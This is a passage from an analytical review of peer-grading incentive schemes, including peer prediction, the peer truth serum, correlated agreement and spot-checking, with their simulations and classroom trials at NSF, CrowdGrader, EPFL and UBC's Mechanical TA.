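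Before the pilot ran, Naghizadeh and Liu simulated a group of 25 applicants in which NSF funded the top 15%. They first tested what happened when an applicant reversed her ranking to hurt strong rivals. Without the bonus, this could raise a borderline applicant's chance of funding by up to 30 percentage points. With the bonus, it lowered her chance by about 8 points.

The bonus was too small to stop favors between friends. When the eighth-best applicant reviewed a friend who was sixth-best, ranked the friend first and reversed the order of the rest, the friend's chance of funding rose by nearly 30 points, while the reviewer's own chance fell by only about 0.3 points. In a group of 25 with no conflicts of interest, an applicant would be assigned a particular friend's proposal about 29% of the time. NSF prohibited applicants from discussing the process with each other, but it sent them the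 names of everyone in their group so they could declare conflicts of interest.

Naghizadeh and Liu also simulated proposals that divided honest reviewers. Controversy hurt the third-best proposal, which could fall much further than it could rise. It helped the ninth-best, because a few enthusiastic reviews gave it a chance it wouldn't otherwise have had. This effect comes mainly from adding up rankings, so removing the bonus wouldn't eliminate it. But the bonus also disadvantages reviewers who happen to receive a divisive proposal, because they are less likely to match the group.

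*A radical change in peer review*, a short news summary, reported that the pilot's reviews seemed about as good as those NSF usually received. It also reported that program managers saved time and that NSF saved money by not holding panels. The agency was considering using the method in other programs.

These results are more reassuring about careless reviewing than about conformity. An applicant could write a thorough, fair review of a bold proposal and still rank it low because she expected others to. To find out how often that happened, NSF would have needed to ask applicants both how they would rank the proposals themselves and how they expected the group to rank them.

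## Choosing a scoring rule that does not pay for empty agreement

NSF's fixed total of points kept applicants from praising every proposal, but an operator who needs grades or labels can't limit how many favorable ones graders give, since all of the work may be good. Theorists have instead proposed paying graders only if they agree more often than they would by chance.

This requires each grader to judge several items. If two graders both call one essay "good", nobody can tell whether they read it. But over many essays, two graders who read the work will agree more often about the same essay than about two different essays, while two who always write "good" will agree equally often in both cases.

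### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh turned this comparison into a payment rule for questions with two possible answers:

reward = *A* − *B*

*A* is 1 if the grader and a peer gave the same answer for the item, and 0 if they didn't. *B* is the chance that they would have matched by answering at random with their usual frequencies:

*B* = *f*₁ × *f*₂ + (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂)

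Here *f*₁ is the share of the grader's answers on other items that are "good", and *f*₂ is the same share for her peer, measured on a separate set of items.

In the simplest version, two people grade essay 1. The first also grades essay 2, and the second also grades essay 3. The first grader gains a point if their grades for essay 1 match, and loses a point if her grade for essay 2 matches the second grader's grade for essay 3. If both always write "good", she gains one point and loses one, so she scores zero.

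In the example where 90% of items are good and graders are right 80% of the time, honest graders call 74% of items "good". They match on 68% of shared items and would match on 61.5% by chance, so honesty earns about 0.065 points per item. If everyone always says "good", they match 100% of the time on shared items and on different ones, and earn nothing. A grader who always says "good" to an honest peer also earns nothing on average. (A simplified formula in Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof gives half of the 0.065, apparently because it lacks a factor of 2, but their conclusions still hold.)

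Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to make an effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Graders can differ in accuracy, and the operator doesn't need to know how accurate they are or how many items are good. But the result holds only if graders who try are right more often than not, items look alike before anyone judges them, and graders don't know who their peer is.

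The main practical weakness is that honest grading earns so little, an average of 0.065 points per item. If a grader values the effort of reading an essay at $1, a point has to be worth more than $15 to make reading worthwhile. Rewards can also be negative, and Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to each to prevent this. An honest grader then averages 1.065 points per item, only 6.5% more than the 1 point averaged by a grader who reads nothing. The gap is larger when items are more varied. If half of the items were good, honest grading would earn 0.18 points per item before the extra point.

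### Paying more for rarer answers

The peer truth serum also corrects for chance, but it does so by paying more for a match on a rare answer. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, give this payment for answer *x*:

reward for a match = *α* × (1 ÷ *R*(*x*) − 1)

reward for a mismatch = −*α*

*R*(*x*) is the share of all other answers, across all items, that are *x*. The operator chooses *α* so that the reward covers the effort.

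In the running example, "good" makes up 74% of honest answers and "bad" 26%. With *α* set to 1, a match on "good" pays 0.35 and a match on "bad" pays 2.85. The table shows what a grader can expect to earn if her peers are honest.

| Her impression | If she reports "good" | If she reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Bad | −0.17 | 0.48 |

After a "bad" impression, she still thinks her peer will probably say "good", but the chance is 62%, below the overall rate of 74%. The chance that her peer will say "bad" is 38%, above the overall rate of 26%. She therefore does best to report "bad", as she saw it, whereas output agreement would have paid her more on average for reporting "good".

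Honest graders earn about 0.17 per item on average. If everyone answers "good", that answer's share is 100%, so a match pays 1 ÷ 1 − 1 = 0.

An earlier version of the rule used fixed frequencies that the operator had to know in advance. If everyone had agreed to say "bad", each match would have paid 2.85. Calculating the frequencies from the graders' answers prevents this, because matching on an answer then pays less as more graders give it.

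Everyone saying "good" is still an equilibrium, and a lone honest grader in such a class loses a point whenever she says "bad". But her expected reward rises quickly if other graders are honest too. Suppose 60% of graders always say "good", the share that gave top marks to everything in the CrowdGrader class, and the other 40% are honest. Only about 10% of answers are then "bad", so a match on "bad" earns 8.6 points. A grader who sees a bad item and reports it honestly has a 15% chance of such a match, and her expected reward is still 0.48 points. On CrowdGrader, she would have lost credit. However, she still loses a point the other 85% of the time, so the positive average may not reassure her.

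### What graders must not be able to agree on

The peer truth serum requires a grader's impression to raise her estimate of the chance that a peer gives the same answer by a larger proportion than it raises the chance of any other answer, which Radanovic and colleagues call the "self-predicting" condition. This is easier to meet than the condition for output agreement, which requires her to think a peer is most likely to give the same answer as her. A guest who gets bad service at a highly rated hotel may doubt that the next guest will too, but she should still think it more likely than she did before. With two possible answers, the condition holds whenever honest graders agree more often than chance.

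The items must also look alike except for the quality that graders are supposed to judge. Burrell and Schoenebeck warn that students might learn to coordinate on superficial features, such as typing errors or the quality of the introduction.

This could pay far better than honesty. Suppose half of the essays are long, and all graders call the long ones "good" and the short ones "bad". They match on every essay, but would match on only half of them by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then pays 0.5 per essay, nearly eight times what honesty earns in the running example. The peer truth serum pays 1, about six times what honesty earns under that rule. Both rules can detect agreement that has nothing to do with the item, but they can't detect when graders agree about the wrong feature of it.

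### Grades on a scale

Peer graders usually choose from more than two grades, and neighboring grades are easy to confuse. This creates a problem for Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule if an operator extends it to longer scales by rewarding exact matches.

Suppose graders can call an essay low, middle or high. Of every 100 pairs of honest grades for the same essay, 12 are both low, 15 both middle and 37 both high. Another 20 pairs contain a low and a middle, 10 a middle and a high, and 6 a low and a high. Honest graders match on 64% of essays, compared with 35.5% by chance, and earn the difference, 0.285. If they all write "low" for essays they consider low or middle, the operator loses a distinction it wanted, but the graders earn more, 0.335, because they match on 84% of essays, compared with 50.5% by chance.

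Correlated agreement, a rule introduced by Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, removes this advantage by also rewarding near misses. For each pair of grades *i* and *j*, the operator calculates

Δ(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*)

*P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that one grader gives *i* and the other gives *j* for the same item, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the overall frequencies of the two grades. A pair scores *S* = 1 if Δ is positive, meaning that the grades occur together more often than chance, and *S* = 0 otherwise. The payment is then

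reward = *S*(both grades for a shared item) − *S*(her grade for a second item, her peer's grade for a third)

In the three-grade example, a low and a middle grade would appear together by chance in 15 pairs out of 100. They actually appear together in 20, so this combination counts as agreement. The other two combinations of different grades appear less often than they would by chance, so they don't count.

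| What everyone does | Exact matches beyond chance | Correlated agreement | Peer truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades honestly | 0.285 | 0.335 | 0.80 |
| Writes "low" for both low and middle | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.68 |
| Always writes "high" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

Under correlated agreement, graders who merge grades no longer earn more than honest graders, but they earn the same. Shnayder and colleagues call their guarantee "informed truthfulness", meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty and any strategy that ignores the work pays less. An operator who cares about the difference between low and middle grades might therefore prefer the peer truth serum, which pays less for merging than for honesty in this example.

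The two rules also need different information. Correlated agreement works with as few as two graders and three items, but the operator has to know which pairs of grades occur together more often than chance. She can estimate this from the reports if there are many items, though the guarantee is then weaker.

The peer truth serum needs enough items to estimate how common each grade is. How many it needs depends on how easily graders confuse neighboring grades and how rare the rarest grade is. In the example, a "middle" impression raises the chance that a peer says "middle" by 67% and the chance that he says "low" by 33%, a ratio of about 0.5. Radanovic and colleagues calculate that ten items are enough for ratios up to 0.65 if every grade makes up at least 20% of the total. If the rarest grade makes up only 5%, ten items are enough only for ratios up to 0.19, and it takes about a hundred to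 cover nearly any ratio the self-predicting condition allows.

### Whether real course grades meet the assumptions

To check how often neighboring grades would cause problems in practice, Shnayder and colleagues analyzed 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions in 17 courses from a large online provider. Most questions offered three grades, and none offered more than five. One question asked whether a piece of writing had "Not much of a style at all", a communicative style or a strong, flowing one.

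Exact matching is safe only if each grade makes every other grade less likely. This was true of about a third of the questions with three grades and none of those with four or five. On most questions, graders rewarded for exact matches beyond chance could therefore have earned more by merging grades.

Longer scales cause problems for the peer truth serum too. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (Shnayder and Parkes, 2016) used three million peer assessments from edX to calculate what graders would have earned under several rules. According to Burrell and Schoenebeck, the paper showed that the self-predicting condition is likely to fail in peer assessment, especially when there are many possible grades.

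Shnayder and Parkes also found that graders would have gained relatively little from making an effort under any of the rules, because peers often disagreed. Rewards varied least under correlated agreement.

These students earned nothing for accuracy, and some probably entered grades without reading the work. Careless grades weaken the correlation between peers, so the data may understate what careful graders would earn. But an operator who introduces one of these rules starts with the graders she has, and the first few who make an effort will be paired with many who don't.

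### A test with students at EPFL

Radanovic and colleagues tried the peer truth serum in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland. Students took three quizzes, in which they filled in missing code and looked for mistakes in a program. They could then earn bonus points by grading classmates' answers against the correct solutions. Teaching assistants graded the same answers, and their grades served as the ground truth.

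The students were split into three groups, which took turns with three rewards: a fixed number of points for taking part, output agreement, and the peer truth serum, which was adjusted so that nobody could lose points or exceed the maximum. Students who all gave the same answer to everything would have earned the maximum under output agreement but only half of it under the peer truth serum. A short tutorial explained each reward and tested whether students understood it.

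For the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the rewards. Radanovic and colleagues then raised the number to ten for the third quiz.

| Reward, third quiz | Students | Grades that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Peer truth serum | 16 | 6.88% |
| Output agreement | 16 | 10.48% |
| Fixed points | 14 | 11.98% |

The peer truth serum differed significantly from each of the other rewards at the 5% level (*p* = 0.026 for output agreement and *p* = 0.0497 for fixed points). Output agreement was not significantly better than fixed points.

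This evidence is encouraging but weak. Each student made roughly 25 to 30 separate judgments on the third quiz, so the error rates amount to about two mistakes per student under the peer truth serum and about three under the other rewards. Taking part was optional, and the groups were small enough that a few careful students could have produced the difference. The *p*-values also don't account for the three comparisons or for the two earlier quizzes, which had shown no effect. A standard correction for the three comparisons on the third quiz alone would require *p* below 0.017, and neither result meets that threshold.

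The test also couldn't reveal much about blind agreement, because graders were right about 90% of the time even when they earned fixed points. They had the correct solutions, which made grading easier than it would be for an essay. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that the experiment doesn't show whether the peer truth serum reduced strategic answers or made students work harder.

Faltings, Pu and colleagues had already tested an earlier version of the rule with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014). The task was to count things, and Radanovic and colleagues report that the bonus corrected workers' tendency to stay close to a number they had seen beforehand. These workers did not appear to settle on uninformative answers, unlike the players who reported M&M's and gummy bears. Shnayder and colleagues note that the counting task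 had many possible answers, which made it harder for workers to coordinate.

### Whether the best graders earn the most

These guarantees all concern average rewards, but a student gets one grade for her grading, based on a handful of submissions, so luck can matter more than skill. In the running example, an honest grader who judges five items under the peer truth serum, with one peer for each, has about a 35% chance of scoring below zero in total. In that case, she earns less than she would have if the whole class had said "good" without reading anything.

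Burrell and Schoenebeck call the missing property measurement integrity, meaning how well a rule's rewards track the quality of each person's reports. They argue that a student who earned a B should get a B, not an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F, even though those odds may average out to something like a B.

Burrell and Schoenebeck tested whether several scoring rules gave the highest rewards to the graders who came closest to the true grades. They simulated classes of 500 students, each of whom graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The graders were all honest, but some made more effort than others, and some were systematically harsh or generous.

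The two simple baselines were output agreement and a rule that, much like CrowdGrader's, paid graders more the closer their grade came to the average of the four grades for a submission.

After enough assignments, rewards based on closeness to the average tracked accuracy almost perfectly. Most peer-prediction rules, including the peer truth serum and correlated agreement, did worse even than output agreement. Another rule, with some of the strongest theoretical guarantees, would have given every student a reward of zero, because it can't work when people grade four submissions on an 11-point scale. Burrell and Schoenebeck had to reduce the scale to two grades to test it.

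These rules did poorly partly because they ignore how far apart two grades are, or use that information crudely. If a submission deserves 7, a grader who gives it 6 has done much better than one who gives it 1. Scoring graders by how close they are to the average reflects this difference, but under the peer truth serum both graders earn the same if their peer gives it 7.

Burrell and Schoenebeck repeated the comparison with 10,857 real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The results were noisier, but the same five rules performed best: the two simple ones and three that used a statistical model of the graders.

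The real data were probably biased toward closeness to the average. Instructors set some of the "true" grades, but an algorithm calculated others partly from the peer grades. A grader who agreed with her peers would therefore tend to look accurate even when they were all wrong. The simulation didn't have this problem, because the true grades were known. But it assumed that graders' errors were independent apart from each grader's own bias, so it left out mistakes that a whole class might share.

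### The rules that measure best are easy to game

Burrell and Schoenebeck next asked how much a student could gain by misreporting. They simulated classes of 100 students in which 10 to 90 used a simple strategy, then switched one honest student to that strategy and recorded how her rank changed.

The two simple rules gave students strong reasons to misreport. When many classmates gave every submission a 10, a student could score well by doing the same, as students in the inflated CrowdGrader class had discovered.

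A subtler strategy, hedging, worked even when few others used it. A student hedges by reporting a grade halfway between her impression and the class average. If the average is 7 and a submission looks like a 3 to her, she reports 5. A very low impression is probably too low, so the other graders are likely to be closer to 7 than she is. Each hedged grade may be more accurate than her raw impression, but if everyone hedges, weak and strong submissions get grades that are too close together.

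The peer truth serum was much harder to game on the Northwestern data, and correlated agreement somewhat harder. The table summarizes the trade-off.

| Rule | Do better graders earn more? | Does misreporting fail to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average grade | Yes, very reliably | No |
| Output agreement | Fairly reliably | No |
| Peer truth serum | Not reliably | Mostly |
| Correlated agreement | Not reliably | To some extent |
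| Best rules with a grader model | Fairly reliably | Mostly |

The rule that the CrowdGrader class exploited is thus close to the one that best identifies good graders when everyone is honest. An operator could reasonably choose it if she trusts her graders or has another way of keeping them honest, but not if she expects students to look for shortcuts.

### Adding a model of the graders

The last row of the table is Burrell and Schoenebeck's answer to the trade-off. It covers rules that compare how often two grades occur together with how often they would by chance, and use the size of the difference, not just its direction. Let *J* be the number of times likelier a pair of grades is for one submission than for two different submissions. One of these rules then amounts to

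reward = ln *J*(both grades for a shared submission) + 1 − *J*(her grade for a second submission, her peer's grade for a third)

*J* is hard to estimate. Two grades from an 11-point scale can form 66 different pairs, and a class of 100 in which everyone grades four submissions produces only 600 pairs per assignment, so many estimates would rest on a few cases.

Burrell and Schoenebeck instead calculated *J* from a model that Piech and colleagues had developed for Coursera. The model treats each peer grade as the sum of the submission's true score, the grader's usual bias, and random error. The operator starts with a guess at the true scores, uses it to estimate each grader's bias, corrects the grades, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. The operator no longer needs to see a particular pair of grades many times to know how surprising it is.

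The model also makes blind agreement unprofitable. Suppose two graders always give 10, and under the model a pair of 10s is *J* times as likely for one submission as for two different ones. The reward is then ln *J* + 1 − *J*, which is about −0.9 when *J* is 3. Because ln *J* + 1 is never greater than *J*, graders who give 10 to everything can never earn more than zero.

In the simulations, misreporting essentially never improved a student's average rank under this rule. Its rewards tracked accuracy better than output agreement did, but not as well as closeness to the average did.

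Adding the same model to the rule that rewards closeness to the average, so that a harsh grader isn't punished for a consistent bias, produced the best measurements of all on the real data. But that version was still easy to game and far from perfect at recognizing effort. In simulated classes of 100 students with ten assignments, it typically put about 65% of pairs of students in the right order of effort, compared with 50% for guessing.

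The simulated graders came from a model similar to the one the rules used, which probably improved the rules' results. Burrell and Schoenebeck deliberately made the two models differ in some details, and the results on the Northwestern data were similar. But the Northwestern students were not rewarded under any of these rules. The test on their data changed only one student's grades at a time, so it couldn't show how a class would respond once students understood the reward.

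### Objections to the whole approach

*Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2018) argues that peer prediction rewards coordination rather than accuracy, and that it always has an uninformative equilibrium as well as the honest one. It proposes using known true scores for a small subset of the work.

The usual reply is that an uninformative equilibrium does little harm if it pays less than honesty. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations in which people gradually adopt whatever has been paying best, and honest reporting was much more stable under rules that made it the most profitable. The experiment with M&M's and gummy bears gives less reason for confidence, because many players answered almost at random once unanimous answers lost their attraction.

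Another objection is that a reward can't be fair if it depends on what other people report. Burrell and Schoenebeck attribute this view to Goel and Faltings, who call a reward fair only if a person's expected payment depends solely on her own accuracy. Burrell and Schoenebeck reject this definition because some of the rules they tested reliably paid better graders more. Their results support this for honest classes, but an honest grader can still lose out when her classmates inflate grades.

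They also expect some of the problems to be smaller when each person judges more items. In the running example, an honest grader has a 35% chance of a negative total after five items, but well under a 1% chance after 500. Few students will grade that many submissions, but a paid worker may label 500 images in a day.

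## Adding checked answers, and how many are needed

An operator who sees only graders' reports can't tell whether the graders agree about an essay's quality or only about its length. To find out, she needs to know the correct grades for some essays.

Checked answers can be used for calibration, as when students in the Coursera design course practiced on staff-graded submissions. One set of graded examples can serve a whole class. *Scaling Success* (Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 122 studies of peer grading, reports that the correlation between peer and instructor grades on a platform called LearnEval rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after calibration. But calibration shows how well people grade when they know the grading counts, and they may stop trying afterward.

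The operator can also hide items with known answers among the real ones, so that people don't know when she is testing them. Or she can wait until they have finished, then choose a random sample of their work and get trusted grades for it, so that nobody can tell in advance which items she will check.

### How much has to depend on each check

If staff check 10% of submissions and each student grades five, about 59% of students (0.9⁵) will have none of the grades they gave checked, and about 41% will have at least one checked.

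When staff check 10% of grades, a careless grade has a 90% chance of going unchecked, so the penalty for being caught has to be larger. If every check exposed a careless grader, the penalty would have to exceed ten times the effort she saved, or a hundred times if staff checked only 1% of grades.

In practice, a careless grade is often right by luck, which raises the stakes further. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, give a formula for work that is either good or bad. A student earns a reward *R* if staff check her grade and agree with it, and nothing otherwise. Honest grading is then her best strategy if the share of grades that staff check is at least

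*c* ÷ (*R* × (*H* − *G*))

Here *c* is the cost of grading the item carefully, *H* is the chance that a grader's honest grade matches the staff grade, and *G* is the chance that she would match it by entering the more common grade without looking at the item.

The table shows this for students and staff who are each right 95% of the time. Honest grades match the staff's on 90.5% of items. A student who always says "good" matches the staff on 50% of items if half of them are good, and on 86% if 90% are good.

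| Share of items that staff check | Students with at least one of five grades checked | Reward needed if 50% of items are good | Reward needed if 90% of items are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.5 | 22 |
| 20% | 67% | 12 | 111 |
| 10% | 41% | 25 | 222 |
| 5% | 23% | 49 | 444 |
| 1% | 5% | 247 | 2,222 |

(Rewards are multiples of the cost of grading one item carefully.)

A company could in principle offer very large rewards for a few checks, but a course has a limited number of marks to give. An advantage of spot checks over every rule in the previous section is that a student's best strategy doesn't depend on what her classmates do.

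If graders are right only 80% of the time and 90% of items are good, no reward is large enough to favor honest grading, because always saying "good" would be right more often, even if the staff grades were perfect. The operator has to reward a correct "bad" more than a correct "good".

Zarkoob and colleagues vary the chance of a check with the grade the student reports. Under their conditions, honesty becomes the best strategy in the 90%/80% example if staff check "bad" about 2.8 times as often as "good" and the reward is at least 23 times the cost of effort. Checking "bad" more often works because students earn nothing without a check, so a student who always reports "good" has fewer chances to earn. If students instead kept full credit unless a check went against them, it would be better, by the same reasoning, to check "good" more often.

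Their best scheme sometimes requires the operator to leave a student's grade unscored even though staff have graded the item. This can happen when two students disagree and staff grade the item because the other student said "bad". Scoring both students against the staff grade would raise the chance of a check for students who say "good".

### Checking some grades and comparing the rest with classmates'

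de Alfaro and colleagues designed a scheme for CrowdGrader that keeps the comparison with classmates. In this flat scheme, the instructor grades a random sample of submissions. The software scores students who graded one of those submissions against the instructor, and scores everyone else against the average of their classmates. In both cases, the loss grows with the square of the difference.

Suppose a class gives 10 to everything, a submission deserves 6, and a student has a 50% chance of being compared with the instructor and otherwise is compared with a classmate. The best grade for her to give is 8, halfway between the two. If her classmates work this out and all give 8, her best choice becomes 7, and if they all then give 7, it becomes 6.5. With a 10% chance of being compared with the instructor, she would start at 9.6, and the class would take much longer to approach the true grade.

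She can do this only if she reads the submission, which takes time. Reading is worthwhile if her chance *p* of comparison with the instructor satisfies

*p* > √(*C* ÷ (*α* × *d*²))

*C* is the marks she could have earned by spending the time on her own homework, *α* is the weight of the review grade, and *d* is how far the class's usual grade is from the true one. Her gain from reading is proportional to the square of *p*, because a lower *p* makes the instructor's grade less likely to count and also moves the best grade for her to give closer to her classmates'. If the instructor halves *p*, the stakes have to quadruple.

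De Alfaro and colleagues give an example in which an extra hour of homework earns one point out of ten, a review takes five minutes, and reviewing counts for 25% of the mark. To eliminate errors of more than one point, *p* has to be at least 50%. In a class of 100 where everyone grades five submissions, the instructor can achieve this by grading 13 submissions. That number grows roughly in proportion to class size, so they recommend the scheme for at most a few hundred students.

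This example is too optimistic because it counts the time for one review, but the student has to do five for the same 25%. In the 25 minutes that five reviews take, she could earn about 0.31 marks on her homework. If she is one point off on every submission, she loses at most 0.25 marks even if the instructor checks them all, so no amount of checking would make her read them. For errors of two points, *p* would have to be about 56%, so the instructor would have to grade 15 of the 100 submissions.

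### A tree of graders

De Alfaro and colleagues also designed a scheme in which the instructor's work doesn't grow with the class. The instructor grades one submission in common with each of, for example, five students, and the software scores those students by how closely their grades match the instructor's. Each of the five also grades one submission in common with each of five more students, who are scored against that student's grades in the same way, and so on. With four levels of students, the scheme covers 780 students, and the instructor still grades only five submissions.

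Everyone in the tree does the same reviewing job, and no student knows which of her assigned submissions were also graded by the person above her. Because the instructor grades honestly, the students at the top do best by grading honestly too. The same reasoning applies at each level below them, so honest grading is the only equilibrium.

When reading takes effort, the penalty has to exceed the effort a student saves by skipping one review, multiplied by the number of people each grader supervises, whatever the size of the class. If each grader supervises five people, the person above a grader sees one of her five reviews, so the penalty has to be more than five times the effort saved.

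The scheme's weakness is that each student depends on those above her. If a student near the top gives 10 to everything, honest students directly below her lose marks, and they have a reason to copy her if they expect her to continue. De Alfaro and colleagues accept that this is unfair, but point out that a student depends only on the few people above her, whereas under a consensus reward she depends on the whole class. They report classroom results only for the flat scheme.

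### What happened in CrowdGrader

The results cover classes of at least 50 students in the first half of 2015. Before CrowdGrader adopted the flat scheme, 24.3% of students across 93 assignments gave top marks to every submission they reviewed. Afterward, 11.3% did so across 31 assignments whose instructors chose to grade some submissions.

The drop is large, but the two sets of assignments came from different classes. The earlier set included the class of 83 students in which up to 60% gave only top marks, and that class's 27 assignments could make up more than a quarter of the set. If an average of 40% of its students gave only top marks, then about 18% did so in the other classes, and that one class accounts for nearly half of the apparent improvement. Instructors who volunteered to grade submissions may also have supervised their students more closely in other ways.

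Instructors who checked top grades agreed with 73% of them to within 10%, and De Alfaro and colleagues conclude from this that collusion to give unjustified top grades "effectively ceased". The other 27% were more than 10% too high, though some of these may have come from graders who were generous rather than colluding. There is no matching figure from before the change, so we can't tell how much the checks helped.

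### Whether rewarding agreement reduces the need for checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that an operator who can check some grades should stop rewarding agreement among graders altogether. Instead, a student would receive a fixed amount for giving a grade that staff don't check.

In the example with two-point errors, a student whose classmates don't read needs a 56% chance of being compared with the instructor before reading is worth her time. Under the flat scheme, which gives her fixed credit the rest of the time, a 31% chance would be enough, because she would no longer lose marks for disagreeing with her classmates.

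Gao and colleagues prove a more general result. They assume that a student can form two impressions of an essay. One takes effort and reflects the essay's quality. The other, such as its length, takes no effort, is irrelevant to quality and is the same for everyone. Suppose that, without checks, all students reporting the effortless impression would be an equilibrium, and that they would earn more than honest graders even if reading took no effort. Then combining checks with peer prediction requires at least as much checking as combining them with fixed pay.

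They show that this applies to every peer-prediction rule they knew of that doesn't require the operator to know in advance how impressions are distributed. These include Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and correlated agreement. The paper's subtitle, *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, slightly overstates the theorem, which allows a tie.

The result is about what it takes to make honesty more attractive than a bad equilibrium, or to eliminate that equilibrium. In a class that is already honest, though, comparison with classmates is a stronger incentive than occasional checks. In the example, a student who is two points off would lose a full mark every time under comparison, but only when the instructor looked under checks alone. Giving unchecked students a fixed reward also means that only those whom staff happen to check can lose marks for careless grading, which de Alfaro and colleagues consider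 unfair.

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Gao and colleagues hold the reward for passing a check fixed, but an operator who can double the reward can halve the number of checks. Gao and colleagues also add up rewards item by item, whereas an operator could pay graders by rank, which often motivates the same effort for less money. Most importantly, they assume that all students can form the same impression without effort, so that those who report it agree perfectly and earn the maximum. Xu and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming that peer prediction is worthless.

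They concede that in many real settings people share impressions that take little effort to form. People who rate a language model's answers, for instance, can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true. They point to a rule by Kong and Schoenebeck that pays people who make more effort for also predicting what the others will say.

Xu and colleagues propose a common scale for comparing the two approaches, called spot-check equivalence. It is the share of items that an operator with perfect ground truth would have to check to do as well as the scoring rule. A value of 0 means the rule is no better than paying people at random, and 1 means it is as good as checking everything.

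They estimated these values in simulations, with error rates taken from a real task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each of 50 workers labeled 50 items, each item received five labels, and the operator paid workers by rank. When workers made a moderate effort, meaning they chose the right one of four answers about 55% of the time, output agreement and the peer truth serum were each worth more than checking 60% of the items. Correlated agreement was worth slightly less than checking 50%. All the rules were worth much less when workers made little effort, because careless peers' answers are a poor standard for judging a worker's own.

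These values, including output agreement's high score, come from a simulation in which workers always reported what they saw and careless ones made random, independent errors. They therefore measure only how well each rule detects effort among people who report honestly. They don't apply to a class where everyone writes "good", which is the case that worries Gao and colleagues. An operator who can't rule out that case can't count on an agreement reward to replace 60% of her checks.

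### Calibration and checks in a real course

James Wright, Chris Thornton and Kevin Leyton-Brown used checks with fixed credit in Mechanical TA, a peer-grading system for a fourth-year course on computers and society at the University of British Columbia. About 70 students a year each wrote an essay of around 300 words every week, more than the teaching assistants could grade alone.

*Mechanical TA*, by Wright and Thornton, describes how a peer grading system worked from 2011 to 2013. Every student began as a "supervised" reviewer. A teaching assistant graded every essay the student reviewed, and only the assistant's grade counted. The assistant also marked the student's reviews, and once these were good enough, the student became "independent". In the later years, an essay by an independent student received the median of three peer grades.

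Independent reviewers received full marks for their reviews unless an assistant checked them. The system selected some essays for checking at random, along with every essay that scored 80% or more, to discourage reviewers from giving everyone high grades. An assistant who found a poor review could also mark the student's earlier ones, which raised the penalty for carelessness without requiring more random checks. Students could also appeal a grade by writing 100 words explaining why it was unfair.

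In 2013, the team added calibration essays from the previous year. Four assistants graded 27 candidate essays and kept the ones they could agree on. This took a lot of time, but it trained the assistants and exposed ambiguities in the rubric. Students could practice on these essays whenever they liked and immediately saw how their grades differed from the assistants'.

Nearly a third of the class became independent after one assignment that year, and everyone had by the end. All but one student kept that status. In 2011, when the standard was lower, many students lost it after checks and appeals. Exam marks were significantly higher in 2013 than in either earlier year. But the team had also introduced a more detailed rubric, scored from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 2, so the calibration essays may not explain all of the improvement.

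The assistants judged independent reviewers' work clearly better than that of supervised reviewers. Some difference was likely because the system had sorted students by the quality of their reviews, but the result does suggest that independent students kept trying once an assistant no longer read all their work.

A rebuilt version reduced the assistants' work at the start of the course. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes a class of 117 students with 77 calibration essays. The share of students who qualified as independent rose from about 40% before the first assignment to about 80% by the second, then stayed near that level. The system can also reward closeness to the consensus grade, but its developers turned this off by default because of Gao and colleagues' result.

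The assistants still wrote 460 reviews for 1,203 submissions, more than one for every three. Supervised students probably accounted for about 285 of these. The remaining 175 or so would cover about one in five of the independent students' essays, including those that students appealed. Zarkoob and colleagues say the steady 80% shows that the system motivated most students to review well, but they had no comparison class without checks.

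Because of the cost of checking, the developers brought back comparisons between students in a different form. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes a version that uses peer and staff grades to estimate how often each student makes an effort and how accurate she is when she does. A student who gives every essay roughly the class average gets a low estimate for effort. The system uses these estimates to decide who needs supervision, to help choose which essays the assistants check, and to calculate students' marks for their grading. Each check also improves the estimates for grades that no assistant looks at.

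### Hiding known answers among the real work

An operator who plants submissions with known grades can test every student several times without grading more work as the class grows. In *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading*, Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2018) propose that half of the papers each student grades be ones staff have already graded. The operator uses these to estimate how harsh and how erratic each student is, then corrects the student's other grades for harshness and gives erratic graders less weight.

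Each student also earns a bonus for how much her report improves the final grades of the other papers. The operator can calculate the bonus only when a paper's author asks staff to regrade it. A consistently harsh grader loses nothing, because the correction removes her bias. In a trial with first-year computing students, this method produced grades closer to the true ones than the median did.

The method assumes that students can't tell which papers staff have graded, but students who talk to each other may be able to. Suppose 100 students grade six papers each, and three of each student's six come from a set of ten staff-graded papers. Each staff-graded paper has 30 student graders, while each of the others has three or four. Two students who compare their lists have a 71% chance of sharing a staff-graded paper, but about a 10% chance of sharing any other. A few such conversations would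 reveal most of the set, and students could then grade those papers carefully and rush the rest.

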